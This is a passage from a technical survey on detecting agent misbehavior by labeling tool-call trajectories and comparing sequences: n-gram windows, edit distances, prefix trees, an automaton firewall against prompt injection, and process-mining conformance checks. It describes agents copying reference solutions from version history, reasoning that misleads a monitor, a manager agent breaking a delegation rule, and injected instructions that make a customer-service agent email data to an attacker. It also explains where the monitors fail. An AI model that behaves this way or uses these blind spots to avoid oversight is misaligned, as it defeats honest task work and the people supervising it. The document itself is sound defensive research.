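The samples differ, so small gaps in agreement mean little. But with the narrowest labels, the models agree with each other far more than they agree with people or than people agree with each other. The models may share biases, so their agreement on a narrow label is weak evidence that the label is right.

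The agent's thoughts could also mislead a labeler, as they seem to have misled Anthropic's monitor, which flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once the model's reasoning was removed. If an agent writes that it is "checking the project's conventions" while it opens the old solution, a model may label the step as checking conventions. Labeling the calls and results separately from the thoughts would at least expose the mismatch.

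### What coarse labels hide

Suppose one agent copies the reference answer and another writes its own.

| Run | Tool calls | Fixed rules | Rules that use context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | `git log -p route.py`, write `route.py`, `pytest` | utility, modification, test | exploration, implementation, verification |
| Honest | `cat graph.py`, write `route.py`, `pytest` | exploration, modification, test | exploration, implementation, verification |

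AgentLens gives the runs identical labels. It labels both viewing the version history and reading a source file as "reading", so the copying run appears to follow good practice by looking around, writing the code and then testing it. Comparing the labels later cannot recover the difference. However, Sahoo and colleagues designed the labels to judge how orderly an agent's work is, not to catch copying.

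The six-category scheme separates these two runs, but only because it puts `git` under utility. An honest agent that installs a package with `pip`, writes `route.py` and runs the tests produces the same sequence as the copying run, "utility, modification, test".

A separate label for reading the version history would fix both mistakes, but it would still match the innocent run D from the previous section, in which a user wanted to know who had introduced a bug. It would also miss an agent that finds the same solution in an installed copy of the software. A label such as "obtains the reference answer" would cover both routes, but only someone who knows the task can assign it.

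Gao and colleagues found a fault that appears only with fine labels. An agent that had edited a web program concluded that its changes had worked, noted that it ought to test them, recognized that it could not run the server, and submitted anyway. Labeled with the 10 actions, this sequence becomes "reasoning, evaluating, evaluating, executing", which could describe almost any careful work. The leaf categories show that the agent submitted work it knew it had not tested. In a further 32 runs, agents recognized such a limit and then submitted in only five, four of the 16 that failed and one of the 16 that succeeded. That is too few to show that the pattern predicts failure.

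Coarse labels mainly hurt discrimination, while fine labels mainly hurt invariance and require more data. Ma and colleagues refine their six categories by adding whether the previous step produced an error and which third of the run the step falls in, which gives 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 labels. That allows 1,296 ordered pairs of neighboring labels, compared with 36 for the original six. With 120 leaf categories, there are 14,400. Most pairs will then be rare even in runs without misbehavior, and two instances of the same misbehavior are more likely to get different labels.

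A vocabulary with several levels partly solves this problem. An investigator can search with broad labels and then compare the narrow ones within the matches. This doesn't help if an event has the wrong broad label, because the search will miss it and its narrow label will never be compared.

### Arguments and results

Sometimes the tool call is ordinary and the misdeed lies entirely in its arguments, as in these invented cases.

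| Label | Innocent step | Misdeed | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| send message | customer list to a colleague | customer list to a stranger | whether the recipient works for the company |
| delete file | a temporary file | the live customer database | whether the agent created the file |
| pay refund | $40 | $4,000 | whether the amount exceeds the agent's limit |

A label works better if it replaces the recipient, path or amount with its role, such as "recipient outside the company". Dropping the value loses evidence of misbehavior, and a label with the exact value won't match when another agent writes to a different outsider. Roles carry over between tasks, but the log rarely states them, so someone has to supply a staff list, a record of which files existed beforehand, or the agent's spending limit.

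A step's result also matters, because a deletion that the system refused is different from one that succeeded, and `git log -p route.py` reveals nothing useful if the history contains no earlier solution. Ma and colleagues' program separately sorts error messages into 15 types, such as failed tests and timeouts, and a label could include the error type. Ge and colleagues' triples go further by recording the state after each action, so a search that found the wrong page can count as a different event from one that found the right page.

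AgentLens also keeps details alongside its labels: the file, the affected lines and a hash, which is a short code computed from the content. To decide whether two steps are equivalent, the program tries four tests in order:

- The content has the same hash.
- Both steps concern the same part of the code, such as one function.
- Both concern the same file, and their line ranges overlap by at least 30%.
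- Both are terminal commands of the same kind, and they share more than half of their words.

These tests suit runs of a single task, which is what Sahoo and colleagues compare. They mostly fail across projects because the files and functions differ. The two history commands at the start of this section, for example, scored 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.5. A hash doesn't help either, because the smallest edit changes it.

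### Wrong labels and new tools

Small error rates add up over a run. If a labeler is right 93.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it labels every step correctly in only 73% of five-step patterns and 8% of 40-step runs. In practice, errors cluster, as AgentLens's do on steps that read files after an edit. A signature that depends on such steps will fail more often than the average suggests, while one built from edits and test runs may barely be affected. Anyone who writes a signature should therefore test the labeler on the steps it contains.

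Rules can also fail to label steps when an agent uses tools they don't cover. Across 132 pairings of a framework with a model, Ma and colleagues' rules left a median of 0.4% of steps unlabeled. But for one agent with its own set of tools, the share was 65%, and the researchers had to exclude that agent from their analysis of what agents spend their steps on. AgentLens also depends on known tools. Sahoo and colleagues tested it only on runs from the OpenHands framework and warn that other frameworks may need new entries in its list of tools and new rules for commands.

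A wrong label is more misleading than "unknown", which at least shows the investigator that information is missing. Suppose a new tool called `export_view` sends a file to an outside server. A rule that classifies every tool with "view" in its name as exploration would make the upload look like reading. Scripts cause a similar problem because `python fix.py` could do almost anything, and the command alone doesn't show what it does.

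A model handles new tools better because it can often label them from their descriptions and results. However, replacing the model may change the labels. Gao and colleagues warn that results become harder to reproduce as companies retire commercial models, and Sahoo and colleagues switched off an optional model in their equivalence tests to keep the results repeatable. After any change to the rules or model, signatures made with the old labels may no longer match, so an investigator has to relabel the old runs too, which requires the raw logs.

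## Comparing sequences of steps

Once every step has a label, a trajectory becomes a sequence of labels that a program can compare with other sequences. Computer security researchers faced a similar task in the 1990s, when they looked for signs that an intruder had taken over a program such as a mail server. They expected a hijacked program to do things in an order it normally wouldn't.

### Short windows from normal runs

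A system call is a request a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the system calls of normal runs. Whole runs rarely repeat exactly, but the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent. The researchers therefore slid a window along each record and stored which calls followed each call at every distance from one to k places. To check a new run, they counted how many of its pairs of calls were missing from this database.

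A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) such pairs. In one of their examples, the run has eight calls and k is 3, which gives 18 pairs. Replacing a single call in the middle creates four pairs that the normal run never produced, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The same method works on agents. In an invented example with k = 1, a normal run is "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit". In a new run, "search, history, diff, edit, submit", the agent copies an old solution from the project's history. The "history" step lists the saved versions, and "diff" displays what changed between two of them. The right half of the table shows the result if the labeler calls both steps "read".

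| Pair in the new run | In the normal run? | Pair with coarser labels | In the normal run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, history | No | search, read | Yes |
| history, diff | No | read, read | No |
| diff, edit | No | read, edit | Yes |
| edit, submit | No | edit, submit | No |

All four pairs are new with the finer labels, but only two are new with the coarser ones, and neither of those indicates copying. One shows that the agent read two things in a row, and the other shows that it submitted without testing. If a copying agent tested its work, the only new pair under the coarser labels would be the two reads, which are harmless.

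Forrest and colleagues tried their method on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. They composed 112 test messages to cover as many normal situations as possible, including forwarded and bounced mail. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls to process the messages, but with a window of six calls, the database held only about 1,500 entries. Each entry recorded a pair of calls and the distance between them. When they checked other common programs against this database, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs were new. The method also detected several known break-ins. But it ignored the calls' parameters, so opening an email and opening a list of passwords looked the same.

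Two years later, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behavior from artificial tests and from programs in everyday use. Normal agent runs can likewise come from test tasks or everyday logs. Test tasks are easier to check for misbehavior but cover fewer situations, which leads to false alarms. Everyday logs cover more situations but may contain misbehavior.

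*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) finds a lot of regularity in agent runs, even though a language model can request any tool at any time, whereas Sendmail's source code limits the order of its calls. The paper turns a whole collection of runs into one automaton, a set of states and permitted transitions, based on which steps directly follow which. Across twelve public datasets, the automata have only 7 to 43 states and reproduce runs that were not used to build them with a fitness of at least 0.997, where 1 means a perfect match.

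This suggests that new runs rarely contain transitions absent from earlier ones, which would keep false alarms low. But an automaton that accepts almost everything may also accept misbehavior. To predict which runs would fail, the study used features of what each run did in each state, not just whether the automaton accepted it. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the best dataset. Many failing runs presumably take ordinary steps in unusual proportions.

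### Distances between whole runs

Another approach is to measure the distance between two runs as a single number. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses three such distances on agents, each ranging from 0 (no difference) to 1.

The Levenshtein distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Fujikawa and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer run:

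d = edits(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

Turning the normal run above into the copying run takes four edits: changing "read" to "history", changing the first "edit" to "diff", and deleting both tests. Dividing 4 by 7 gives 0.57.

The Jaccard distance compares the sets of neighboring pairs in the two runs, A and B:

d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The normal run has five different pairs and the copying run has four. They share none, so the distance is 1. With the coarser labels, they share two of the seven different pairs found across both runs, and the distance falls to 0.71. Unlike the share of new pairs, this distance also increases when the new run lacks pairs that the normal one has.

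The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores order and compares how often each type of step occurs. If step type i makes up a share pᵢ of one run and qᵢ of the other, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, then

d = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)),

where a step type that is missing from a run adds nothing to that run's sum. Tests make up 2/7 of the normal run and none of the copying run, for example. Over all step types, the distance comes to 0.65.

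Covering similarity measures how well pieces of known runs can be combined to rebuild a new one. A program cuts the new run into as few consecutive pieces as possible, where each piece must either appear unbroken in a known run or be a single step. If a run of n steps needs c pieces, then

similarity = (n − c + 1) / n.

An exact copy of a known run needs one piece and scores 1. The copying run needs five pieces for its five steps and scores 0.2. The pieces can come from different known runs, so this measure can compare a run with a whole collection at once.

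The next table compares five runs with the same normal run. It shows covering similarity subtracted from 1 so that larger numbers always mean a bigger difference.

| Run compared with the normal run | Levenshtein | Jaccard on pairs | Jensen-Shannon | 1 − covering similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying run | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Copying run, coarser labels | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
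| Honest run that reads before searching | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Honest run with two more rounds of "edit, test" | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Normal run with "history, diff" inserted after "read" | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the agent copies the solution but otherwise works normally. By Levenshtein distance, this run is closer to the normal one than either honest variation. By Jaccard distance, it is closer than the honest run that only swapped two steps. The other two measures rank it as the most unusual of the last three rows, though covering similarity does so only narrowly. All four measure how much two runs differ, but misbehavior depends on which steps differ.

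Reordering steps doesn't change the Jensen-Shannon distance. That is useful when the order is arbitrary, but it means the distance can't distinguish an agent that checks for permission before sending an email from one that checks afterward. Moving a long block of steps can greatly increase the Levenshtein distance, which may count every step in the block, while the pairs and the covering pieces change only at the block's edges.

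Repetition affects the two measures in almost the opposite way. Each extra step adds to the Levenshtein distance, but a set of pairs records only whether each pair occurs. An agent that pays the same refund ten times in a row would therefore have a Jaccard distance of 0 from one that pays it three times.

With all of these measures, the same change counts for less in a longer run. If the normal run had 100 steps and the agent inserted "history, diff" in the middle, the Levenshtein distance would be 2/102, or 0.02. One minus the covering similarity would be 0.03, and the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0.10. The Jaccard distance usually shrinks more slowly, because long runs repeat many of their pairs. A program can reduce this dilution by scoring short stretches separately and reporting the most unusual one.

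Distances between whole runs are also a poor way to search for repeats of a known case. Suppose an investigator has confirmed the copying run above and wants to find similar ones. Another agent copies a solution with the steps "history, diff, read, edit, test, submit". Its Levenshtein distance from the confirmed case is 3/6, or 0.50. An honest run, "search, read, edit, submit", is closer, at 2/5 or 0.40, because most of its ordinary steps match. Searching for the relevant fragment, such as "history" followed later by "edit", works better. This search finds both copying runs and skips this honest one, although it would also flag a programmer's assistant that consults the history for good reasons.

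Fujikawa and colleagues use the distances to test whether language models that are close together on a map behave alike. They place 100 models on the map according to the probability each model assigns to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, then run the models on ordinary tasks. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, each model's five nearest neighbors on the map behaved more like it than the remaining models did. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations when measured by pairs of consecutive actions, 0.88 by Levenshtein distance and 0.52 by how often each type of action occurred. The three measures ranked in the same order in the other three environments.

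Models therefore have recognizable habits, which show more clearly in the order of steps than in their frequencies. Some of the distance between two runs reflects which model produced them, so it is safer for an investigator to compare a run with normal runs by the same model. Fujikawa and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so they could not separate these habits from the variation between runs of a single model.

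### Merging several good runs

A single normal run is a poor standard, because agents can solve the same task in different ways. A prefix tree combines several runs by storing their shared beginnings once. Take three good runs:

- search, read, edit, test, submit
- search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit
- search, edit, test, submit

The tree starts with "search" and then branches into "read" and "edit". The two runs that continue with "read" take the same steps through the first test, after which one submits and the other edits again.

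Such a tree is very strict if used to accept or reject runs. It would reject "search, edit, test, edit, test, submit", because it checks a run's whole history and no good run combined the shorter start with a second round of editing. A database of neighboring pairs would accept that run, since every pair in it occurs somewhere in the three good runs. But it would also accept a run with a thousand rounds of editing and testing, because it checks each step only against the previous one.

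AgentLens, whose labeler and equivalence tests came up in the previous section, builds such trees for coding tasks. Sahoo and colleagues merge steps from different runs when they pass one of those tests. A new run does not have to follow one branch exactly. It receives a score from 0 to 100, made up of four parts:

- Structural alignment (20% of the score) measures whether the run visits the steps of the best-matching branch in roughly the right order. In one of their examples, a run matches all six steps of a branch, and six of its own eight steps have a match. Combining 6/6 and 6/8 as an F1 score gives 0.86.
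- Coverage (15%) is the share of all steps in the tree that the run matches, in any order.
- Coherence (30%) rewards forward progress from exploration to implementation to verification.
- Timing (35%) divides the run into thirds and compares the mix of labels in each third with the mix in the tree, using the quantity under the square root in the Jensen-Shannon distance.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula for coherence is

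(f + o) / (f + o + b) × (1 − r/n),

where f is the number of forward moves between stages, o the number of moves into orchestration, b the number of backward moves, r the number of blind retries and n the number of transitions. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four retries in 12 transitions scores 6/8 × 8/12, or 0.5. A run that explores, edits and then tests scores 1.

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They built each tree by merging five passing runs, and 47 tasks had enough passing runs for this. That left 1,815 runs, 1,136 of which passed the benchmark's tests. They never scored a run against a tree that included it. They had set the four weights beforehand, using 278 other runs.

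The table shows how well AgentLens and three simpler methods separated passing runs from failing ones.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best match among single passing runs | 0.805 |
| AgentLens | 0.766 |
| Comparing embeddings | 0.701 |
| Comparing words, with rare words counting more | 0.672 |

An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Both methods based on text did worse than AgentLens, by 0.065 and 0.094, which supports comparing labeled steps rather than wording. The best method, however, compared each run with every available passing run and kept the closest match. Its advantage may come partly from having more runs to compare with, since each tree contained only five.

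Sahoo and colleagues still prefer the tree because it shows where a run departs from the known solutions, which helps a person reviewing a long log. On one task, the tree splits at the eighth step into two families of solutions. When an agent edits a file that belongs to neither, AgentLens can point to that step, while the closest match gives only a score.

In a small test on one task, the choice of runs to merge into the tree explained 64% of the variation in AUROC, and the order of merging them explained 36%. For seven of ten combinations of runs, the order made no difference.

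AgentLens also found that many successful runs were not well executed. Sahoo and colleagues used a second score with similar components to classify 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In 42 of these runs, the agent repeated attempts until one worked. In 41, it made a partial repair that the tests were too weak to catch. In 19, it made a quick change without checking it, and in five it explored for far too long.

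The remaining 15 were sound solutions that differed from those in the tree. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that these are false alarms, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 9.4%. The rate also depends on the cutoff and the trees. In a later check with trees rebuilt without runs by the model being scored, the rate was 8.3%.

These labels describe the quality of an agent's work, not whether the agent is malicious. An agent that retries blindly may not be breaking any rule. In the previous section's example, a copying agent got the same broad labels as an honest one, so copying doesn't necessarily lower the scores for coherence and timing, which make up 65% of the total.

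The other parts of the score could detect the copying, but only if no run in the tree also copied. Sahoo and colleagues add any run that passes the tests to the tree, and copied solutions usually pass. If copying is common on a task, the tree will probably contain it. Careless runs that pass the tests also enter the trees. Thirty of the 47 tasks had at least one lucky pass that could become part of a tree. Excluding all lucky passes from the trees raised the lucky rate from 8.3% to 9.2%, so the effect was small here.

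A low score can still be a useful lead. In one run that passed, GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug and never edited the program it was supposed to repair. Sahoo and colleagues classify this as an incomplete solution, but an investigator would also want to find out why the tests passed.

### Blocking calls that don't fit

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) uses sequences to stop misbehavior before it happens. An attacker may hide instructions in something an agent reads, such as a customer's message, and each resulting tool call may look legitimate. In Dang's example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. The hidden instructions tell it to email the attacker immediately after reading the ticket. A scanner that checks each call separately may allow this because sending email is part of the agent's job, but in normal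 runs an email never directly follows reading a ticket.

The firewall is an automaton built from tool calls in runs known to be harmless. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it, so "send email" after "read, write" is a different state from "send email" after "read". A transition exists only if the agent made it in one of those runs. Dang removes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, because they provide too little data to set reliable limits.

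Each transition also has bounds on the call's parameters:

- A number must lie within the range seen in the harmless runs, widened by 5% at each end.
- A value from a fixed set of options must be one that occurred before.
- A text must have an embedding close to the average of earlier texts. For sensitive parameters such as file paths, it must match an earlier value exactly.

When an agent requests a tool, the firewall looks up the transition and checks these bounds. If either check fails, the firewall blocks the call and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else. The bounds apply to the call's parameters, which Forrest and colleagues ignored in their work on system calls.

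Dang tested the firewall on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, making 1,000 attempts at each of five kinds of attack in every scenario. Three scenarios had structured workflows: customer service, operating a computer system and managing a database. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in these three scenarios. Aegis is an existing firewall that mostly judges calls one at a time.

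| Defense | All attacks | Multi-step data theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Dang's firewall | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Both firewalls | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The biggest improvement was on multi-step theft, where the order of calls carries the most information, but not all of the improvement came from comparing sequences. In the customer-service scenario, where the agent had 15 tools, 42% of these attempts failed because they needed a tool that the agent had never used in the harmless runs. A simple list of permitted tools would also have stopped them. In the computer-operation scenario, where the agent had 45 tools, the share was 15%.

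The harmless runs came from a different benchmark, ToolBench, so some attacks may have stood out because the benchmarks differ rather than because the attacks were malicious. A harder test would use harmless and malicious runs of the same tasks.

The firewall rarely disrupted legitimate work. Of 100 harmless runs that Dang had kept out of the training data, two failed because of a blocked call. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. The firewall blocked 12 calls in total, but the failure count leaves out interruptions that the agent recovered from. When Dang increased the number of recorded runs from 500 to 5,000, the failure rate fell to 0.2%, while attack success rose only slightly, to 2.6%. The firewall typically delayed each call by 2.2 milliseconds, mostly to compute text embeddings.

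Choosing how many earlier tools to include in each state involves the same tradeoff as choosing between pairs and prefix trees. Dang wrote attacks that begin with three normal steps. When each state included only one earlier tool, all of these attacks succeeded. With two, 45% did, and with three, none did in the structured workflows. But the failure rate for harmless tasks rose from 2.0% to 3.2% with four earlier tools and 7.1% with five, because longer histories are rarer and more legitimate ones are missing from the data.

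This is why the method suits fixed workflows. The customer-service agent had 15 tools, but the automaton permitted an average of only 1.8 of them in each state. Agents with more open-ended tasks take more varied paths, so the automaton has to permit more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a trip-planning agent and 12.6% of the time against a research agent, and the average over all five scenarios was 5.6%. Changes to the agent also cause problems. Replacing a fifth of its tools without updating the automaton made 24% of harmless tasks fail.

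A coding agent would probably be harder still, because it does so much through the terminal that its tool names reveal little. The firewall would therefore depend almost entirely on whether each command resembles earlier ones, unless someone first replaced the commands with event labels.

The firewall's log could also help identify recurring misbehavior. For each blocked call, it records the state, tool and parameters. Two attacks with completely different wording may both try to send an email directly after reading a ticket, and an investigator could group them by that transition. Dang did not test this, and legitimate but unusual calls would end up in the same groups.

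*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that builds an automaton from a written policy instead of recorded runs. The policy can require an agent to search the inbox before it forwards or replies to an email, for instance, and can limit the parameters of each call. The system also stores the details of completed calls so that later rules can refer to them. A developer could use this to permit a reply only to the sender of an email the agent had found, whoever that was. Dang's automaton can't express such a rule, because its bounds apply to each call's parameters separately.

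A written policy needs no record of normal behavior, so misbehavior in old logs can't become part of it. But somebody has to anticipate every legitimate order of steps, because *Sapien* denies any call the policy does not permit.

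## Process mining: checking runs against a model of the process

Dang's firewall and *Sapien* both compare an agent's steps with a description of the orders in which they may occur. Researchers call such a description a process model when it covers a task from beginning to end. Process mining is the field that builds these models from records of past work and checks new records against them. Auditors use it to check whether employees follow the rules for tasks such as handling insurance claims.

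Process mining starts with an event log. Each event has a case (such as one insurance claim), an activity (such as "approve") and a time. Many logs also record the person who acted. For agents, the case is usually one run and the activity is an event label. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists systems that store an event before and after each step. With both times, an investigator can see whether two steps overlapped.

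### Discovering a model

Building a model from a log is called discovery. Van der Aalst and de Medeiros (2005), in *Process Mining and Security*, made an early case for using it to catch intruders and fraud. They objected that methods based on short patterns, including Forrest's, ignore the structure of the process. Their α-algorithm takes every pair of activities and checks whether one ever directly follows the other:

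- If y follows x but x never follows y, then x leads to y.
- If each follows the other in some case, they are parallel, and their order doesn't matter.
- If neither follows the other, they have no direct connection and may be alternatives.

Take three invented runs of an agent that sends advertising emails on request:

- open request, check consent, look up address, send email
- open request, look up address, check consent, send email
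- open request, ask supervisor, send email

The algorithm finds that the consent check and the address lookup are parallel and that asking the supervisor is an alternative to both. In the resulting model, the agent opens the request, either does both parallel steps or asks the supervisor, and then sends the email.

Suppose an agent opens a request, looks up the address and sends the email without checking consent. Every pair of neighboring steps in this run occurs in one of the good runs, so a database of pairs would accept it. The process model rejects it because both parallel steps must come before the email.

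The basic algorithm mishandles short loops, which are common in coding. If agents edit, test, edit and test again, each activity directly follows the other, so the algorithm treats them as parallel and produces a model that allows testing before editing as well as after. An extended version handles such loops.

Van der Aalst and de Medeiros use a web shop to illustrate process mining for security. The algorithm builds a model from four acceptable visits, and the model also accepts a fifth, legitimate visit that combines the steps in a new way. The model rejects a visit in which the customer's order goes through without the step "Provide Password", and it shows where the visit went wrong. If only that step matters, an investigator can check just the fragment "Provide Password, then Process Order" without a complete log of customers' other actions.

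When the model rejects a harmless visit, the investigator can add that visit to the log and rebuild the model. The investigator can also remove visits that later turn out to be break-ins and rebuild it again. But the algorithm learns only the order of activities, so a model with a loop for login attempts permits any number of them until somebody adds a limit by hand.

### Aligning a run with the model

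Comparing a log with a model is called conformance checking. One way to do it is to build an alignment, which pairs the steps of a run with the steps of a path through the model. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, 2012) allows three kinds of moves: the same step in both the run and the model, a step only in the run, or a step only in the model.

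Suppose the model of a coding task is "search, read, edit, test, submit", and an agent's run is "search, history, edit, submit". This is the best alignment:

| Run | search | history | – | edit | – | submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | search | – | read | edit | test | submit |

Matching steps cost nothing, and every other move costs 1. One extra step and two missing ones therefore cost 3. In the worst case, nothing matches, and the alignment goes through all four steps of the run and all five of the model separately, for a cost of 9. Fitness compares the two:

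fitness = 1 − cost / worst-case cost = 1 − 3/9 = 0.67.

PM4Py, an open-source process-mining library, calculates it the same way. If the model has several paths, the program looks for the one whose alignment has the lowest total penalty. The worst case uses the path through the model with the lowest penalty.

An older technique, token replay, goes through the run step by step and counts the points where the model cannot continue. RWTH Aachen's *Are we following the expected process?* explains that token replay is easier to compute than an alignment but can mislead because it makes each decision locally, while an alignment is guaranteed to find the closest path through the model.

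Different deviations can carry different penalties. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a higher penalty for skipping a payment than for skipping a minor check, and a lower penalty for replacing an activity with a similar one. An investigator could likewise assign a penalty of 20 to a skipped consent check and 1 to a skipped formatting step.

Fitness depends heavily on the model. Van der Aalst and colleagues use a log of 1,391 reimbursement requests that followed 21 different sequences. A model that permits only the most common sequence has a fitness of 0.8, although only 455 of the requests (33%) fit it exactly. Another model has perfect fitness but also lets an employee decide on a request five times in a row without examining it. A model that lists the 21 sequences also has perfect fitness, but it rejects every new sequence, even reasonable ones.

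### Using the deviations as a signature

The score shows how far a run is from the model, and the alignment also shows which steps are responsible. The next table compares three runs with the same coding model. In the first two, the agent copies an old solution from the project's history. In the third, an honest agent edits without reading first and runs a formatting tool instead of the tests.

| Run | Fitness | Extra steps | Missing steps |
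|---|---|---|---|
| search, history, edit, submit | 0.67 | history | read, test |
| search, history, read, edit, test, submit | 0.91 | history | none |
| search, edit, format, submit | 0.67 | format | read, test |

The first copying run has the same score as the honest one, and the second scores much better than either. But both copying runs have a "history" step before "edit" that the honest run lacks. An investigator can look for copying in runs of any length by searching for that deviation.

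Whether a step counts as a deviation also depends on the task, which helps avoid flagging harmless runs. When a user asks an agent to find out who introduced a bug, reading the history is part of the job, so a model of that task includes the step and the alignment shows no deviation. A search for the "history" label alone would flag such runs. Alignment avoids this only if the investigator knows which model applies to which run.

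Counting deviations across a whole log can reveal misbehavior that nobody has named. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) notes that frequently skipped activities show where a process regularly goes wrong. A signature can also be more general than a single activity. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) describes deviations as small pieces of a process model with placeholders, such as "some activity, skipped". It uses these to insert known faults into models for testing, but the same form would let one signature cover skipped checks in many tasks.

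A list of deviations can be ambiguous, though. If the model expects an edit before a test and the agent does them in reverse, one alignment marks the test as both extra and missing, while an equally good one marks the edit that way. A program has to break such ties consistently, or two identical faults could get different signatures. A missing step is also weaker evidence than an extra one, because a skipped step and an unrecorded one look the same in the log. An agent might also skip looking up a customer's consent because the framework had already inserted that information from memory.

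### Grouping runs and comparing good ones with bad ones

A model that has to cover very different runs tends to have so many branches that it is hard to follow, or to permit almost anything. Trace clustering avoids this by grouping similar runs and building a model for each group.

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses embeddings to group agent runs by what the user wanted, then turns each group into a reusable program. El Yadouni and Li would rather have too many groups than too few, because splitting one task produces two valid programs, while merging two tasks spoils the result. They also remove failed attempts and lookups whose results were never used. For one recurring task, requesting money through Venmo, 34 recorded calls shrank to 11.

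Such cleaning makes sense for building programs but is risky for finding misbehavior. If an agent opens a colleague's private file and does nothing with it, no later step uses the result, so the cleaning could discard the call. Clustering can also make common misbehavior look normal, because runs that copy an old solution might form their own group with its own model.

An investigator who already has labeled cases can also use deviance mining, which trains a classifier to find out what separates normal cases from deviant ones. Deviant cases may have broken a rule or done unusually badly or well. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) compared many kinds of features on real business logs. Patterns of activities did only slightly better than counts of how often each activity occurred. Agent logs may differ, but this is a good reason to try simple counts first.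 Counts ignore order, though, as the Jensen-Shannon distance does.

### A manager that did its workers' job

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to a calculator made of three agents. A decomposer was supposed to split up expressions, a calculator agent to compute with math tools, and a manager to coordinate them. The manager was instructed to delegate and not to call tools itself. The researchers ran the program 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and treated each run as a case. Each activity combined the name of an agent with the name of a tool.

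In most runs, the manager called the math tools itself. The labels had to name the agent to reveal this, because a log that recorded only "addition" or "division" would have looked the same whichever agent did the work. The process model also showed the calculator agent using a tool for evaluating parentheses. The input had no parentheses, but the language model had sometimes added them around part of the expression.

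Fournier and colleagues divide the model's branches into decision points, which the developer's instructions call for, and variation points, which come from the agents' unpredictability. To classify a branch, they used a language model to search the instructions for a matching statement.

The researchers tried this on a branch where, after a division, either the calculator agent or the manager did the addition. The language model cited an instruction to add after dividing and labeled the branch as implied by it. But the instruction doesn't specify which agent should add, so the answer missed the problem, as the researchers acknowledge, and a person has to check such verdicts. An unintended branch also isn't necessarily misbehavior. The manager broke an explicit rule, but the needless parentheses were harmless.

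Giving the manager an empty list of tools did not fully stop it from calling tools. It stopped only after the researchers also made the wording of the task and its role stricter.

Fournier and colleagues also calculate how many runs such an analysis needs. To estimate the share p of runs that take a branch, within a margin of error E, the required number is

n = Z² p(1 − p) / E²,

where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a margin of five percentage points, a branch that half of the runs take requires 385 runs. A second rule concerns branches that nobody has seen yet. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch at least once, n must satisfy

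(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch with a frequency of 1% at least once, so 290 runs are slightly too few. The shortfall is greater at the branch after division, which only 122 runs reached. A 1% alternative there would have had a 29% chance of never appearing.

Being confident of seeing a branch that agents take once in 10,000 runs would require about 30,000 runs, whether the branch is harmful or innocent. A rare but legitimate way of doing a task will probably be missing from a model built from a few hundred runs, and the first agent to use it will cause a false alarm.

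Members of the same group later used repeated runs to repair agents' instructions (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Feature Analysis*). They mined a workflow view from the runs, a graph in which each node collects the instances of one action and the edges show transitions between actions. They then compared what the agents wrote at each node in good and bad runs. In one example, an access-control agent had the instruction "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted", which leaves it unclear whether to reject a user who is only one of the two. Comparing runs in this way can't reveal faults that occur in every run, so they added a separate check for those.

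### Checking small units instead of whole runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem of varied runs by breaking each run into smaller units. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. The system is separate from the Aegis firewall that Dang used.

One agent in the TraceAegis paper sends patients to the right hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptoms, asks for recommended departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopedics and psychiatry, in either order. From many normal runs, TraceAegis infers that the departments are on the same level. It therefore splits this run into two execution units that share the first two steps, but one ends in orthopedics and the other in psychiatry. Any combination of departments,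 in any order, is acceptable if each unit is familiar from normal runs.

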